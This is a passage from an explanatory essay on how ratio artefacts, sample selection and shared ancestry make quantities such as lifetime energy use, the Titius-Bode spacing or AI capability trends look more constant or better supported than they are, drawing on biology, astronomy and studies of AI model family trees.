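ln y = ln x + ln c

Because c has nothing to do with x, a line through many such points has a slope of about 1. The share of variation it explains is:

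R² = var(ln x) / [var(ln x) + var(ln c)]

The variance of ln c is exactly 1 for a uniform random fraction. If ln x has a variance of 9, R-squared is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Nee and colleagues drew 50 imaginary mothers from a distribution with that variance, multiplied each weight by a random fraction, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average R-squared was 0.90, and 95% of the runs fell between 0.80 and 0.96. Many published invariants had R-squared values in the same range, which is exceptionally high for ecology.

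The line looks convincing because x is on both sides of the comparison. It correctly shows that heavier mothers have heavier young, but this is unsurprising. The line is very little help in predicting a particular weaning weight, since the middle 90% of the ratios run from 0.05 to 0.95, a 19-fold range.

Nee and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on birds. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith had described the ratio of adult mortality to the number of eggs laid each year as approximately constant, at about 0.2, in species as different as the tree sparrow and the wandering albatross. In the underlying data, the ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. The plot had an R-squared of 0.84, but Nee and colleagues could reproduce that value from the spread of mortality rates and of lifetime egg numbers, without assuming a constant ratio.

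Savage and colleagues replied that this null model did not match the observed data. They had a fair point about the choice of random fraction, since real weaning ratios may well vary less than a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Nee and colleagues had already noted that a range from 0.5 to 0.9 would be just as easy to defend. But a ratio can vary less than the null model assumes and still be far from constant. If the range is 0.5 to 0.9, R-squared is even higher, yet the ratio still varies almost twofold.

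Nee and colleagues recommended comparing the variation in a proposed invariant with the variation in other quantities that do not depend on the scale of measurement. A rough version of this comparison is possible for the 12 mammals in Speakman's residual test. Their energy use per gram per day varies 33-fold, their maximum lifespan 22-fold and their lifetime energy use per gram 11-fold. Multiplying daily energy use by lifespan therefore removes some of the variation, but predicting the lifespan of the marmot or the little brown bat from a typical lifetime total would still be wrong by a factor of about three.

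## How the choice of cases can create a constant

Rubner's five animals had lifetime energy totals within a factor of two. Austad and Fischer (1991), in *Mammalian Aging, Metabolism, and Ecology*, calculated lifetime energy totals for 164 mammals, and the highest was 28 times the lowest. Two researchers with accurate measurements can therefore disagree about whether a quantity is constant because they studied different animals. Sample selection, deliberate or not, determines which cases enter a dataset, and its several forms distort patterns in different ways.

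### Four forms of selection

Imagine twelve species, three at each of four body masses, with these lifespans in years:

| Body mass | Short-lived species | Typical species | Long-lived species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 g | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 kg | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 kg | 16 | 32 | 64 |

On logarithmic axes, a line through all twelve species shows lifespan doubling with every tenfold increase in mass. A line through only some of them can be very different.

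Researchers most often select cases by convenience, using whatever someone has already measured. Suppose the figures for the two smaller sizes come from laboratories, which prefer short-lived species because the work ends sooner, and those for the two larger sizes come from zoos, which prefer hardy species. The data are then 2, 4, 32 and 64 years, and lifespan seems to rise 3.5-fold with every tenfold increase in mass.

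Selection by fame can flatten the line instead. If a reference book lists only species that are notable for living at least 16 years, six of the twelve qualify, and the line through them rises just 1.4-fold per tenfold increase in mass. This happens because a 100-gram species has to be exceptional to get into the book, while every 10-kilogram species gets in. (Some datasets of AI models also admit only notable ones.)

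Range restriction means that the cases cover only a small part of the possible range, so the quirks of individual cases can determine the slope. If lifespan typically doubles with each tenfold increase in mass, but a species can live half or twice as long as is typical for its mass, then comparing a 10-gram species with a 100-gram one could show lifespan halving, from 8 years to 4, or rising eightfold, from 2 years to 16. Comparing the 10-gram species with a 10-kilogram one would show a rise of between 1.3-fold and 3.2-fold per tenfold increase in mass.

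Someone who chooses cases after seeing the plot can get a perfect fit to a false rule. In the table, choosing the 100-gram, 1-kilogram and 10-kilogram species that all live 16 years would make lifespan look constant. Choosing species of the three smallest sizes that live 2, 8 and 32 years would make lifespan appear to quadruple from one size to the next. Researchers rarely choose cases this crudely. More often, they find a reason to exclude each case that misses the line. Some of these reasons may be good, but nobody looks for reasons to exclude the cases that fit.

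### From five mammals to 164

Rubner used a convenience sample, because people knew the average lifespans mainly of animals they kept. All five species were domesticated placental mammals, so the sample included no marsupials, such as kangaroos, and no species that fly or hibernate. The species varied widely in size, but the smallest was the guinea pig, and most mammal species are smaller than that.

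Austad and Fischer included many more kinds of mammal and paid particular attention to bats and marsupials. These groups are useful for testing the rate-of-living hypothesis because their metabolism often differs from that of other mammals of the same size. Marsupials tend to burn less energy at rest than placental mammals, and many bats let their body temperature drop to save energy.

The strong form of the hypothesis, with its fixed lifetime total, failed badly. *The rate-of-living theory is wrong*, a blog post by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, quotes the survey's main results. Lifetime energy use ranged from 39 to 1,102 kilocalories per gram. It varied nearly fourfold among bats alone and nearly tenfold among marsupials, so lumping unlike groups together doesn't fully explain the spread.

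For the weak form, that a faster metabolism shortens life, Austad and Fischer tested three predictions:

- Marsupials should outlive placental mammals of similar size, because their metabolism is slower.
- Species that let their body temperature drop should outlive similar-sized species that keep it constant.
- Bats that keep a constant body temperature should live about as long as flightless placental mammals of similar size.

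The data supported none of them. *Life history, ecology and longevity in bats* (2002), a later study of 64 bat species, found that the longest recorded life of a bat is on average 3.5 times that of a flightless placental mammal of the same size. Individuals of five of the species have lived more than 30 years in the wild. But Austad and Fischer used resting metabolism, so their results do not rule out the link with total daily energy use that Speakman and colleagues found in small mammals.

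A larger sample will include more extreme cases, so comparing a range across 164 species with a range across five is not entirely fair. Suppose lifetime totals follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If Rubner's 1.9-fold range were typical of five randomly chosen mammals, 164 mammals should span a little over fourfold, far less than 28-fold. Conversely, if 28-fold is typical of 164 mammals, five random ones would fall within a 1.9-fold range only about 5% of the time. Rubner might have been that unlucky, but more likely his animals were unusually alike.

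The wider sample also makes humans look less exceptional. Rubner's human total of 726 kilocalories per gram is well within the range that Austad and Fischer found, although the comparison is rough because he used average lifespans and left out the years of growth.

Selection also affects which individual animals enter the data. Speakman and colleagues point out that a species' longest recorded lifespan comes from a single animal and may not reflect how long the others live. It also depends on how many animals people have observed. If lifespans in a species average 10 years and typically vary by 2 years, the oldest of ten animals will reach about 13 years and the oldest of a thousand about 16.5. A popular zoo species can therefore seem to live a quarter longer than an obscure one that ages at the same rate. Speakman and colleagues suggest defining maximum lifespan by the longest-lived 5% or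 10% of a population, which would mostly solve this problem.

The popular idea of a fixed number of heartbeats per lifetime has a similar weakness. Lemire criticises an essay in which the science-fiction writer David Brin called the lifetime heartbeats of elephants and mice, both mammals, "remarkably similar". Lemire's counterexample is parrots, which can live to 75 and have hearts that beat up to 600 times a minute. Even at a tenth of that rate, a parrot's heart would beat 2.4 billion times in 75 years, about two and a half times the supposed allowance of 956 million.

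### The Titius-Bode rule

Astronomers once had a constant that rested on just six planets. In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius described a pattern in their distances from the Sun, and Johann Bode made it famous a few years later. In astronomical units (AU), where 1 is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, the rule is:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

Venus has n = 0, Earth has n = 1, and so on outwards. The constant is the factor of 2 by which the second term grows at each step.

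| Body | Discovered | Rule (AU) | Actual distance (AU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Ancient | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | Ancient | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | Ancient | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (asteroid) | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | Ancient | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | Ancient | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.22 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.07 |

The rule needed two allowances from the start. Mercury should have n = −1, which gives 0.55 AU, but Titius and Bode dropped the second term, which amounts to setting n to minus infinity. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, remark that the only reason to do this is that it fits better. The other allowance was an empty place at 2.8 AU, between Mars and Jupiter.

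The rule had been fitted to six planets, but it also matched two bodies discovered later. William Herschel discovered Uranus, whose distance from the Sun is within 2% of the next one in the sequence. Bode urged astronomers to search the gap at 2.8 AU, and Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres there. These matches are better evidence than the original fit, since nobody could have chosen the formula to fit bodies that nobody had seen.

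But neither success is overwhelming evidence for the rule. In the outer solar system, each predicted distance is roughly twice the previous one, so a planet placed at random on a logarithmic scale would have about a 6% chance of landing within 2% of a predicted distance. Ceres turned out to be one of many asteroids. Vesta, another large one, is 16% closer to the Sun than the rule predicts, and the whole asteroid belt has far less mass than any planet.

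Neptune's distance then differed from the rule's prediction by 22%. When Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930, its distance of 39.5 AU was close to what the rule had predicted for Neptune. A defender of the rule could now skip Neptune and put Pluto in its place, but that would clearly be choosing the cases after seeing the data.

Statisticians disagreed about how impressive the fit was. Hayes and Tremaine recount that I. J. Good calculated in 1969 that the evidence favoured a real law by a factor of 300 to 700. Good had counted the asteroid belt, left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, and guessed that the omissions deserved a fivefold penalty. Bradley Efron replied in 1971 with a different null model, in which the gaps between planets always grow with distance from the Sun, and the odds fell to 8 to 5. Efron remarked that fitting a three-parameter curve to ten points with three exceptions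 takes a statistician to "the far edge of the known world". Hayes and Tremaine were not satisfied with Efron's null model either, because no physical process requires the gaps to grow.

Hayes and Tremaine based their own null model on a physical constraint. Planets that come too close disturb each other's orbits, so a solar system that has lasted for billions of years cannot have planets too close together. They placed nine imaginary planets at random between 0.2 and 50 AU, with uniform probability on a logarithmic scale, and threw out every system in which two neighbours were too close. They used nine versions of this spacing requirement, from none to one so strict that it took 2,820 attempts on average to get an acceptable system. For each version they collected 4,096 systems and fitted a general form of the rule, distance = a + b · c^n, with a, b and c free to vary.

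Our solar system fitted three to six times better than the average random system when there was no spacing requirement, but this advantage largely disappeared under stricter requirements. Between 15% and 70% of the random systems fitted better than ours, depending on the requirement and on how many planets the fit could ignore.

Spacing alone produces such a pattern. Suppose each planet has a clear zone that extends on each side by a fraction V of its distance from the Sun, and these zones cannot overlap. If the planets are packed as tightly as possible, each one is (1 + V) / (1 − V) times as far from the Sun as the one before it. If V is one third, the distances double exactly. Looser packing makes the ratio less regular, but the planets still cannot bunch up.

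Hayes and Tremaine then gave the random systems the same exceptions that astronomers had given ours. Each system could have one empty place and ignore up to three planets, which meant trying 260 fits per system and keeping the best. With these exceptions, our solar system did stand out, and its misfit was 10 to 30 times smaller than the average for random systems. Hayes and Tremaine attribute this to the choice of exceptions, since earlier astronomers had designed them to fit this one system. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have chosen a set of exceptions for each random system after looking at it, then checked how often ours still fit better.

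*Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion. It examines the 32 planetary systems, including ours, that were known to have at least five planets. They fitted a rule of this type much better than 4,000 random systems did, which the paper takes as support for a universal physical law. Even the random systems had an average R-squared of about 0.90, because distances listed in order can only go up. However, the random systems did not have to pass a stability test. Hayes and Tremaine had already found that a real system beats random ones of that kind and mostly loses its advantage once the random ones have to be stable. The new result extends the regularity to other stars, but it does not show that anything beyond stability is responsible.

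### Kurzweil's milestones

A chart of world history has the same difficulty, and someone also has to decide what counts as a case. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technological change is accelerating towards a "singularity" around 2045, when it would become fast enough to transform human life. One of the book's first charts plots major events from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took until the next one (*Countdown to Singularity*, on the book's website). On logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line.

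Much of the data behind this and related charts came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who later became a critic of the singularity. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes collecting 302 events from various timelines and grouping them into 28 major milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. On average, each milestone is about 2.2 times closer to the year 2000 than the one before. The wait for the next milestone is therefore a little over half the time remaining until 2000, and this fraction is the chart's implied constant.

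If every wait between events is a constant fraction, about half, of the time left before a fixed date, the waits shrink towards zero and infinitely many events have to happen before that date. *The 21st Century Singularity* points out that Kurzweil's curve is hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity at a particular time, which an exponential curve never does. Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before his book came out. Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) extended the line to the present and found that it implied inventions as important as the computer should be arriving about a week apart.

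The main objection to the chart is that people record recent events more densely than old ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber illustrates this objection in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* with an imaginary historian in 1525. Printing reached the West around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 96 years, so the historian would have expected history to converge around 1540. In *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber suggests as a general explanation that people may devote equal amounts of memory to exponentially longer periods as they go further back. He also gives his own list of events that fits a halving pattern to within about 10%, and warns readers not to take it too seriously.

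A null model shows how much such a habit could explain. Suppose historians choose 28 events at random from a logarithmic timeline, so that the last 100 years get as many events as the 900 years before them. If the list runs from the Big Bang to five years ago, a plot like Kurzweil's will have an R-squared of about 0.97 and a slope close to 1, as a constant fraction requires. The straight line would appear whether or not history was speeding up.

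When Kurzweil was charged with picking his events, he replied that many independent lists show the same acceleration. This is a good answer to the suspicion that one author chose convenient events, but a weaker one to Schmidhuber's point that the list makers were all Kurzweil's contemporaries and might share a bias. If they all remember recent events best, all their lists will show acceleration.

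The lists were not all independent either. Modis says only twelve of his fifteen timelines were. One of the others contained his own guesses, and another had arrived without dates, which he filled in himself. Both drew heavily on the twelve. Some of the remaining data were weak for other reasons. One list, for example, was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only one timeline, by the astronomer Carl Sagan, covered the whole period with dates. Most of the rest came from specialists who covered a limited period in detail, so the number of events in a given period depends partly on which specialists Modis found.

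Modis raised the memory objection against his own work in 2012, after someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He replies in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the very greatest milestones are unlikely to be forgotten, and that the six most recent, from the Renaissance onwards, have most of the influence on his forecasts. This makes it less likely that he has missed an old milestone, but a recent event may look as important as the printing press now and much less important in 500 years.

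The chart's forecasts are also hard to score, because there is no agreed rule for what counts as a milestone. Modis fitted an exponential curve to the amount of change each milestone brought, and the curve put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reports that none of them occurred. Someone else might have counted the smartphone or the breakthrough in deep learning.

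Modis preferred the slower forecast of an S-shaped curve, which put the next milestone in 2033. He now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone, ten years earlier than forecast. He has also compiled a new set of 128 events, including 25 from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the paper names only four new human contributors. Each of them saw the existing list and suggested one or two additions rather than drawing up a list independently.

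World population growth did accelerate, and population figures do not depend on anyone's opinion of what was important, although the early ones are estimates. The population grew by about 0.3% a year between the middle of the 17th century and 1850, from 700 million to 1.2 billion, and by about 1.3% a year in the 20th century, from 1.6 billion to 6 billion. The acceleration did not continue. On the curve that Modis fits to the population data, the number of people added each year peaked in 1997.

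## Why related cases are not independent evidence

Modis's fifteen timelines contained fewer than fifteen independent opinions, because some of them drew on the others. Similarly, lions and tigers are alike largely because they inherited the same kind of body and metabolism from a common ancestor, so a biologist who has measured one learns little by measuring the other. A survey of 164 mammals therefore provides fewer than 164 independent tests of the rate-of-living hypothesis. A plot of 100 AI models likewise provides fewer than 100 independent data points if many of the models were derived from others in the plot.

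### How forty species can amount to three

A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, such as birds or bats. A clade effect is a pattern across species that comes from a few inherited differences between clades rather than from many separate cases.

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, illustrated the problem with two imaginary species that differ in brain weight and body weight. Two points always lie on a straight line, so they cannot show that the two weights are related. Suppose each species gives rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species. A biologist who picks 50 of the 200 at random and plots them will probably find a significant correlation, even though the plot still reflects only the difference between the two original species. Picking at random does not help, because all 200 are near-copies of one or the other.

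Felsenstein also simulated a less extreme case, with 40 species in two clades of 20. The two traits evolved independently, and neither clade showed a relationship between them. A line fitted to all 40 species still had a significant slope because the clades happened to differ in both traits. Felsenstein calculated that the plot had "more nearly 3 than 40" independent points.

The exception is a trait that adapts almost at once to an animal's present surroundings. Ancestry leaves no trace on such a trait, so each species counts separately. Felsenstein doubted that this happens often, and asked biologists who assume it to say so.

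### Independent contrasts, step by step

Felsenstein's remedy was to analyse differences between relatives instead of the species themselves. Whatever separates two sister species arose after they split, so it is independent of whatever separates another pair. The method assumes that traits evolve by Brownian motion, which means that they take many small random steps up or down, and that the variance of the total change is proportional to the time elapsed. The biologist then repeats four steps:

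1. Find two species on the family tree that are each other's closest relatives.
2. Subtract one's trait values from the other's. This difference is a contrast. Divide it by the square root of the total branch length between the two species, so that pairs with more time to diverge do not dominate.
3. Replace the pair with their common ancestor, and estimate its traits by averaging theirs, with more weight on the species that has the shorter branch.
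4. Lengthen the ancestor's own branch, because its traits are only an estimate. For branches of length v₁ and v₂, the addition is v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂).

Each round removes one species from the tree, so n species give n − 1 contrasts.

In an imaginary example, species A and B belong to one clade and have (metabolism, lifespan) values of (1, 10) and (2, 11). Species C and D belong to another and have values of (8, 3) and (9, 4). The correlation between metabolism and lifespan across all four species is −0.96. If the species were independent, chance would produce a correlation that strong only 4% of the time, which passes the usual 5% threshold for significance. But within each clade, the species with the faster metabolism lives longer.

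Suppose each pair split 1 million years ago and the two clades split 10 million years ago. The ancestors' estimated values are (1.5, 10.5) and (8.5, 3.5). Each ancestor's branch is 9 million years long, and step 4 extends it to 9.5.

| Comparison | Difference in metabolism | Difference in lifespan | Total branch length | Contrasts after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | +1 | +1 | 2 | +0.71, +0.71 |
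| D minus C | +1 | +1 | 2 | +0.71, +0.71 |
| Second clade minus first | +7 | −7 | 19 | +1.61, −1.61 |

Only one of the three contrasts is negative. Their correlation is −0.44, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance 56% of the time. (The calculation forces the line through zero because the biologist's choice of which species to subtract from which is arbitrary.) All the support for "live fast, die young" comes from one split, and anything else that changed at that split could explain the pattern equally well.

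The correlation also depends on the tree. It would be −0.88 if the clades had split only 2 million years ago, and zero if they had split 25 million years ago. Felsenstein admitted that biologists rarely know the tree in such detail, and that Brownian motion is a doubtful model when several lineages face the same weather or predators. He suggested instead comparing only pairs of clearly close relatives, such as two seals, two bats and two deer, and counting how often the two traits differ in the same direction. This method doesn't need a detailed tree, but it discards at least half the data.

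### Metabolism and lifespan after correcting for ancestry

Biologists have since applied contrasts to the rate-of-living hypothesis. De Magalhães, Costa and Church (2007) report one of the larger tests in *An Analysis of the Relationship Between Metabolism, Developmental Schedules, and Longevity*. They took maximum lifespans from AnAge, a database of animal ageing, and resting metabolic rates from published compilations. They subtracted the metabolic rate that body mass predicts, then calculated contrasts for 300 mammals.

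Lineages that had evolved a high metabolism for their size did not tend to have shorter lives. Chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong 68% of the time. Repeating the test with 36 groups of at least three species each, to reduce the effect of unreliable lifespan records, also showed no relationship. There was none among 167 bird species either, but that result corrects for body mass and not for shared ancestry, because the bird data failed a check that the ancestry correction requires.

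Across 108 rodent species, those with a high metabolism for their size had significantly shorter lives for their size, as the hypothesis predicts, but the relationship was no longer significant once de Magalhães and colleagues corrected for ancestry. In 47 marsupials, a weak negative relationship remained after the correction and accounted for about 10% of the variation, but it disappeared when they adjusted metabolic rates for body temperature. They tested several groups of mammals, so finding one weak relationship is not very surprising.

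The correction does not remove every relationship. After it was applied, mammals that mature late for their size still lived longer as adults, although the link was weak among the 606 individual species. The correction can also reveal a relationship. A plain comparison of 73 bat species found no significant link between body mass and lifespan, but the corrected comparison showed that larger bats tend to live longer.

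De Magalhães and colleagues, like Austad and Fischer, used resting metabolism, so their results do not rule out the link that Speakman and colleagues found between lifespan and total daily energy use.

Stark, Pincheira-Donoso and Meiri (2020), in *No evidence for the 'rate-of-living' theory across the tetrapod tree of life*, extended the question to land vertebrates, including reptiles and amphibians. The theory predicts that having a high body temperature or actively searching for food shortens life, because both speed up metabolism. They found no evidence for the theory.

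The dispute matters to palaeontologists, who cannot measure the metabolism of a fossil. Newham and colleagues estimated the lifespans of two early relatives of mammals, *Morganucodon* and *Kuehneotherium*, from growth layers in their teeth. The animals seemed to have lived longer than modern mammals of the same size, which Newham and colleagues took as evidence of a slow, reptile-like metabolism. Meiri and Levin (2022), in *Revisiting life history and morphological proxies for early mammaliaform metabolic rates*, challenged the assumption that animals with slower metabolisms live longer. Without that assumption, a long life is not evidence of a slow metabolism, and warm-blooded mammals may have evolved tens of millions of years earlier than the inference implies.

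*Fundamental equations linking methylation dynamics to maximum lifespan in mammals* (Horvath, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the theory as "largely" debunked by methods that account for body size and ancestry. The paper cites earlier analyses for this claim and does not add a new one, so it reflects current opinion but is not a further test of the theory.

### The dispute over Kleiber's exponent

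The rate-of-living constant also depends on how steeply metabolism rises with body mass, which biologists still dispute. White and Seymour (2003), in *Mammalian basal metabolic rate is proportional to body mass^2/3*, analysed 619 mammals. After allowing for body temperature, digestion and ancestry, they found an exponent of 2/3, as in the old surface law, rather than Kleiber's 3/4. Digestion raises metabolic rate, and the animals that hardly ever stop digesting, such as cattle, are also large, so including them makes the fitted line too steep.

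If one mammal is ten times heavier than another, its predicted metabolic rate is only 21% higher with an exponent of 3/4 than with an exponent of 2/3. But across a millionfold range of mass, the predictions differ by a factor of 3.2.

Clade effects can raise or lower the estimated exponent. *Metabolic Scaling in Birds and Mammals* (Gavrilov, Golubeva and colleagues, 2022) compiled resting metabolic rates for 1,817 species. A single line fitted to all of them had an exponent of 0.676, which seems to support 2/3. But the birds weighed 0.5 kilograms on average and the mammals 20 kilograms, and birds burn about 30–40% more energy than mammals of the same mass, so the birds raise the light end of the line and flatten it. Fitting a separate level for each of six clades, with a common slope, increased the exponent to 0.725.

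*Metabolic rate, sleep duration, and body temperature in evolution of mammals* (Gavrilov, Golubeva and Bushuev, 2023) compares those levels using the same species. The table gives each clade's own exponent and its metabolic rate relative to that of passerines (the order that includes songbirds) at equal mass.

| Clade | Species | Relative metabolic level | Exponent | Exponent after correcting for ancestry |
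|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotremes (such as the platypus) | 3 | 0.26 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Marsupials | 84 | 0.44 | 0.753 | 0.746 |
| Placental mammals | 730 | 0.57 | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Ostriches and their relatives | 9 | 0.53 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Other non-passerine birds | 404 | 0.75 | 0.691 | 0.708 |
| Passerines | 587 | 1.00 | 0.668 | 0.642 |

Much of this evidence supports an exponent of 3/4. The exponents for marsupials and placental mammals are both close to 3/4, and correcting for ancestry hardly changes them. For mammals as a whole, the corrected exponent is 0.735, with a standard error of 0.009, which is consistent with 3/4 and far from 2/3. Kleiber had no mechanism to explain the exponent, but in 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the biologists James Brown and Brian Enquist derived 3/4 from a model of branching networks, such as blood vessels, that supply every part of the body.

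Passerines are a problem for that defence, because their exponent is about eight standard errors below 3/4. Anyone proposing a universal mechanism would have to explain why it works differently in 587 species of bird. It is also unclear whether the clades share one exponent. Gavrilov and colleagues preferred a common slope because a statistical criterion that heavily penalises extra parameters narrowly favoured it, but a more lenient criterion favoured separate slopes. In mammals, White and Seymour's exponent of 2/3 depends on adjustments for temperature and digestion as well as ancestry, so correcting for ancestry alone cannot settle the exponent's value.

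Gavrilov and colleagues also report a higher metabolism in clades that diverged more recently. That may be true, but the trend has only six points, one for each clade. One point is based on three species, and three of the six clades are birds, which share much of their evolutionary history. Including 1,817 species makes the estimate for each clade more precise, but it doesn't add points to the trend.

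The rate-of-living hypothesis depends less on the exact exponent for metabolic rate per gram than on whether it cancels the exponent for lifespan, which would make lifetime energy use per gram constant. In the data of de Magalhães and colleagues, total metabolic rate rises with mass to the power 0.713, so the rate per gram scales with an exponent of −0.287. Lifespan rises with an exponent of only 0.153. Lifetime energy use per gram should therefore fall as mass increases, differing by a factor of five between mammals whose masses differ 200,000-fold. Leaving out bats, which are small and long-lived, reduces the factor to about three.

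### Family trees of AI models

AI models have ancestors in a more literal sense than most technologies do. A developer trains a base model on a very large collection of text. The same developer, or someone else, can then fine-tune it by training it a little further for a particular purpose. The fine-tuned model starts with all of the base model's learned parameters. Models with no common ancestor may still share an architecture or training data.

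In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted a method from population genetics to reconstruct these relationships. They treated each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as the variant of that gene the model carries. They gave each model 128 unfinished texts, 32 times each, and calculated how often two models continued them in the same way. A standard algorithm then used these similarities to draw a family tree.

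The study covered 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and the trees mostly grouped them into their known families, such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, whose true history is public, the tree based on mathematical text had exactly the right branches. Three models from different organisations, OPT, Pythia and one version of Falcon, ended up close together. Their developers had all used some version of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as training data. Models from different developers therefore may not be independent cases either.

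Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict benchmark scores. Because scores can be strongly correlated within a model family, they removed one whole family at a time, fitted the prediction to the rest, and tested it on the removed family. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68. If they had removed single models instead, the prediction could have relied on other models in the same family and looked more accurate than it was.

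Biologists' methods do not transfer perfectly to AI models. Mistral 7B is both in the sample and an ancestor of other models in it, whereas the common ancestors of living species are usually extinct. The method of independent contrasts also requires a tree whose branches never rejoin, but a model may have several parents, because developers can merge two models or train one on the outputs of a rival's model.

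Related models also make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models from 20 providers. It measured how well two models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts could be compressed together, which indicates how much structure the answers share. It then subtracted the result for the same answers with their characters shuffled, so that length and letter frequencies would not count. The prompts were unrelated to the ten sets of test questions.

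Pairs of models that wrote more differently gave the same wrong answer less often, even when the researchers held ability and similarity of meaning fixed. The average correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), a modest effect that roughly halved when they used a stronger measure of meaning. It was still useful. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

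Tieman and Markou also had to account for dependence in their own statistics. Their 38 models make 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so one odd model can affect 37 data points. To estimate their uncertainty, they repeatedly drew random sets of models rather than pairs. Their study concerns shared errors on individual questions and does not estimate a trend over time, but it gives forecasters evidence that models from 20 providers are not 20 independent attempts at the same problem.

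### How many data points a trend contains

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of a language model's performance depends on its developer. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer.

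Many of the models in that sample are closely related. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models descend from only 211 base models. The researchers calculated a fine-tuned model's compute from the amount of text its base model was trained on, so models with the same base usually have almost the same compute value. This resembles Felsenstein's example of two species with 100 daughters each, but with 211 parents instead of two.

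A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what such a sample is worth:

effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

Here n is the number of models, m is the average number per family, and ρ is the correlation between models in the same family after controlling for the other variables in the analysis. If models in the same family were identical, ρ would be 1 and the 770 models would count as 211 independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, they would count as about 330.

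Models from the same developer form a larger family. The ten major developers in the study account for 122 models. The developer explains about 15% of the variation in these models' scores, and 36% remains unexplained by compute, date or developer. That makes ρ about 0.3, so the 122 models are equivalent to fewer than 30 independent ones. The true number could be lower, since the formula treats the ten developers as independent of one another.

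Treating each developer as a single data point would go too far, because Mertens and colleagues found large differences between models from the same developer. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Models from the same developer can also be the best evidence for some purposes. If a developer trains the same design at five sizes, comparing them shows the effect of compute more clearly than comparing five unrelated models would, for the same reason that comparisons between sister species are useful. But those five models provide very little evidence about how fast the industry improves from year to year.

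The estimate of yearly improvement is fragile. In the full sample, models from the last period needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score than models from the first period, about a year and a half earlier. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.2, which the researchers could not distinguish statistically from no improvement. Splitting these models by size gives a factor of about 1.7 for the smaller half and about 50 for the larger half. Part of this instability comes from the narrower range of compute in each half, which makes the effect of compute harder to estimate. The researchers allowed for related errors within each developer when they calculated their uncertainty, but that adjustment is unreliable with only about ten developers.

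Inheritance over time can weaken a trend even more. Suppose that capability follows Felsenstein's Brownian motion with a steady upward drift, so that each new model starts where the last one finished and keeps its lucky or unlucky steps. The best estimate of the growth rate is then the total rise divided by the number of years, and its standard error is:

standard error = σ / √T

where σ is the typical size of the random change in one year and T is the number of years. The number of models does not appear in the formula. If capability rises by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, σ is 0.3 and the record covers four years, the standard error is 0.15. The doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 18 months, whether the plot shows ten models or a thousand. An ordinary regression would treat every model as new information and report a much narrower range as models accumulated.

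This is a worst case, and Felsenstein's exception for traits that adapt quickly applies to AI as well. A developer chooses the training compute for each model separately, so one unusually large model need not lead to another. If compute soon returns to the trend after each deviation, extra models do make the growth rate more certain. But budgets and data centres carry over from one year to the next, so the deviations may last. A forecaster can check this in the residuals. If models from the same family, or from the same few months, tend to fall on the same side of the trend line, the plot has fewer independent data points than models.

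## What exceptions show about a proposed rule

Most bats outlive other mammals of their size, so they fall above the line that relates lifespan to body mass. Someone who believes in the line can correct such cases, ignore them or change the rule. The reasonable choice depends on why the cases don't fit.

### Three reasons a case can miss the line

An apparent exception may come from a bad measurement. *Eusocial reproduction selects for longevity* lists the longest recorded life of a house mouse as 4 years, but *Comparative genomics reveals convergent signals associated with the high metabolism and longevity* (Matsuda and Makino, 2024) lists it as 6 years. A species can move a long way on the plot depending on which record you use.

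The exception may also be ordinary scatter. If species typically miss the line by a factor of 1.5, the most extreme of 1,000 species should live about 3.7 times as long as predicted, so finding one such species would not be evidence against the line.

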